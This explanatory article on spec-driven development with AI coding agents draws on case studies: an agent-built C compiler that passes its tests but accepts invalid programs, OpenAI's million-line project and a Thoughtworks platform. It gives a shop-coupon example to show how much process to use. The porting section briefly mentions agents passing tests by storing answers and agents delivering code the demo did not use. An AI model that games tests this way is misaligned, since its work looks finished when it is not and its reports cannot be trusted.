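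The finished compiler passes the full torture suite. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on their SpecBench task for C compilers, which the agents had not used during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents that attempted the task on their own had a median gap of 55 points.

About 50 of the held-out tests failed, and nearly all of those were among the 61 that contain an invalid program. A compiler should reject such programs with an error message. The following program contains the same mistake as one of them:

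```c
int reduce(int price, int discount) { return price - discount; }
int main() { return reduce(50, 5, 1); }
```

Claude's compiler accepted some invalid programs without an error or warning. One passed three numbers to `reduce`, a function that takes two, which GCC rejects. The compiler also accepted a variable defined twice and a number set to the text "hello". The torture suite contains only valid programs, so no test had failed because of such a mistake and the agents had nothing to repair.

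The 14.5-point gap also understates how much worse the compiler did on new tests, because half of the held-out tests came from the torture suite itself. If the compiler passed all 150 of those, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. But it passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine several features, so it was a working compiler with one large omission.

Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as the product of continuous human supervision and conclude that even careful guidance leaves a gap. Carlini describes agents that worked mostly by themselves while he improved their tests. In both accounts, a person chose the tests and didn't notice that they left out invalid programs. Carlini also reports that the compiler produced slow programs and relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux, and that new features often broke old ones.

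The shop would make the same omission if every test used a valid coupon code. A customer who typed SPRING1O, with the letter O instead of a zero, might then get a crash or even a discount.

### A product without handwritten code

The team in OpenAI's *Harness engineering* had no such ready-made requirement. It started with an empty project in August 2025. Five months later, the project contained about a million lines of code, added through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product. The company estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

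The engineers described tasks in prompts and kept the specs, plans and design decisions in the project, because an agent can't read an agreement that exists only in a chat or in someone's head. An `AGENTS.md` file of about 100 lines pointed to these documents. To test the application, each agent could start its own copy, operate it in a browser and read its logs. Custom linters enforced the structure of the code.

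A million lines in five months is about 9,500 per working day, far more than three people can read. Human review was optional, and agents did most of the reviewing. Agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. For a while, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It later wrote down its principles and had agents do the cleaning in the background.

OpenAI sells the agent that did the work, and the tenfold gain is its own estimate of the time saved compared with a handwritten version that nobody wrote. The account gives no fault rate to compare with other products. The team also didn't yet know how well the structure would hold up over several years, when poor design usually becomes expensive.

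### An enterprise platform in four weeks

*From specification to production* (Kartik, 2026) reports an even larger time saving. The consultancy Thoughtworks had agents build a platform with several services, cloud infrastructure, operational tools and automated tests. People described everything in ordinary language and wrote no code. The work took four weeks, compared with an estimated 96 weeks by traditional means.

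Thoughtworks sells software development, and the 96 weeks are an estimate for a project nobody carried out. But even if the estimate is four times too high, 24 weeks of work took four. Kartik says the figure applies to this project and isn't a general measure of productivity.

The most useful part of the account is its advice on giving requirements. The shop could apply it like this:

| Advice | For the coupon change |
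|---|---|
| State the result, not the method | "Customers can see that a coupon has expired", not "add a date check to the checkout page" |
| Report the symptom, not the supposed repair | "The message appears, but the total still includes the discount" |
| State constraints openly | "The database change must be safe to run twice" |
| Point to existing patterns | "Show the message in the same way as the one for an unknown code" |
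| Test each piece before starting the next | Check the stored date before working on saved carts |

People's work on the project was to understand the problem, describe it precisely and judge the result. Kartik gives no figures for defects or later maintenance. A platform that works after four weeks may still contain faults that, like the compiler's, appear only when someone tries something the tests don't cover.

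### Choosing how much of the workflow to use

InfoQ's article recommends the full method for difficult work with many constraints, where the model is capable but makes mistakes. It advises against it for throwaway scripts and for tasks the agent reliably gets right the first time. Piskala sees some value in a spec even for prototypes and one-off features, provided nobody has to maintain the spec afterwards. The two positions are compatible, because writing a few sentences that the team later discards takes little effort.

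Sogeti Labs, part of a consultancy, suggests three questions: whether the requirement is stable enough to write down, whether more than one person or agent will work on it, and whether it will still be in use in three months. These are sensible, but they omit the cost of a mistake and the state of the existing tests. A fuller procedure could go through four questions in this order:

1. **Can someone say what the software should do?** If not, build a quick prototype to find out, and write the spec when the answer is known. If the owner only needs to settle a few details, as with the coupon, have the agent ask about them first.
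2. **What would an unnoticed mistake cost?** If someone would see it at once and could easily undo it, a short prompt and a look at the result are enough. If it could lose money or expose customer data, add approved tests, held-out scenarios and a human review.
3. **Would the existing tests notice if the agent broke something?** If not, write tests of the current behaviour before changing it, and have a person check that this behaviour is what the shop wants.
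4. **How long will the code be in use?** For code that lasts a week, discard the spec with it. For code that lasts years, keep the tests and either maintain the spec or clearly mark it as a record of a finished change.

A rough calculation helps with the second question. The extra work is worthwhile if

cost of the extra work < reduction in the chance of a fault × cost of the fault

Suppose that writing the coupon requirements and approving the tests takes an hour, and that a wrong deadline would leave the owner with 20 hours of refunds and complaints to handle. The hour saves time overall if it lowers the chance of that fault by more than 5 percentage points. It very probably does, because the questions about midnight and saved carts are still open. For a new banner colour, where a mistake takes five minutes to fix, even removing all risk of a mistake would not justify an hour.

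| Work in the shop | Main consideration | Sensible process |
|---|---|---|
| New banner colour | Anyone can see a mistake | A prompt and a look at the page |
| One-off sales report | Wrong totals look plausible | A prompt, then a comparison with one month's known total |
| Coupon expiry | Real money, a few unclear details | Short spec, approved tests, repair loop, one human review |
| A second currency | Many connected rules, used for years | Maintained spec, missing tests first, separate tester, held-out scenarios, gradual release |

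An agent's speed can be used to argue both for and against putting effort into requirements early. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American insurer GEICO, warns that misunderstanding a requirement does more harm when an agent can build the wrong thing so quickly. Critics of long specs can reply that the agent can also replace it quickly. Who is right depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. A wrong banner is noticed and fixed within a minute, but a wrong coupon deadline can go unnoticed until the first coupon expires, and by then other code may depend on it.

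### Porting old code and exploring a new idea

Porting, which means rewriting a program in another language or for another system, suits the workflow particularly well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so it can serve as the oracle. Suppose that the shop wants its discount code in a language that also runs in the phone app. The harness can send the same orders through both versions:

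```python
for order in sample_orders(100_000):
    assert new_total(order) == old_total(order)
```

The harness reports each difference to the agent as a failure, with the exact input and both results. Nobody has to calculate 100,000 prices, and an agent can't pass by storing the answers if the harness chooses new orders each time. The sample needs to include invalid codes, times around midnight and winter dates, or the port could have the same kind of omission as the C compiler.

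Comparing new code with a reference program won't reveal bugs that both share. If the old code wrongly ends coupons at midnight UTC, a faithful port will do so too, and the comparison will show no difference. The comparison also can't show whether the new code is in the right place. Ma and colleagues gave agents a working web page table to rebuild, and several still delivered a library that the demo didn't use.

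The workflow is a poor fit for an unclear product idea. Suppose the owner wonders whether a loyalty scheme would bring customers back, but nobody knows yet whether customers want points, discounts or early access to sales. An agent would readily turn the idea into a detailed spec with dozens of tests, and the finished code could pass them all while customers ignore the scheme. The tests would also make the first guess harder to abandon, which is the real danger behind the comparison with waterfall projects.

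Here it is better to have the agent build two or three rough versions in an afternoon, with invented customer data and no connection to real payments, and show them to a few customers. If the customers like one, the team can write down what it does, decide the details and build it properly.

The risk is that the rough version goes live because it seems to work. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes how its author built a first few apps caring only about features and never asking about design or risk. The post argues that those questions don't come up in a demo unless an experienced engineer is there to ask them. For the loyalty scheme, one such question would be what happens to a customer's points when they return an order.
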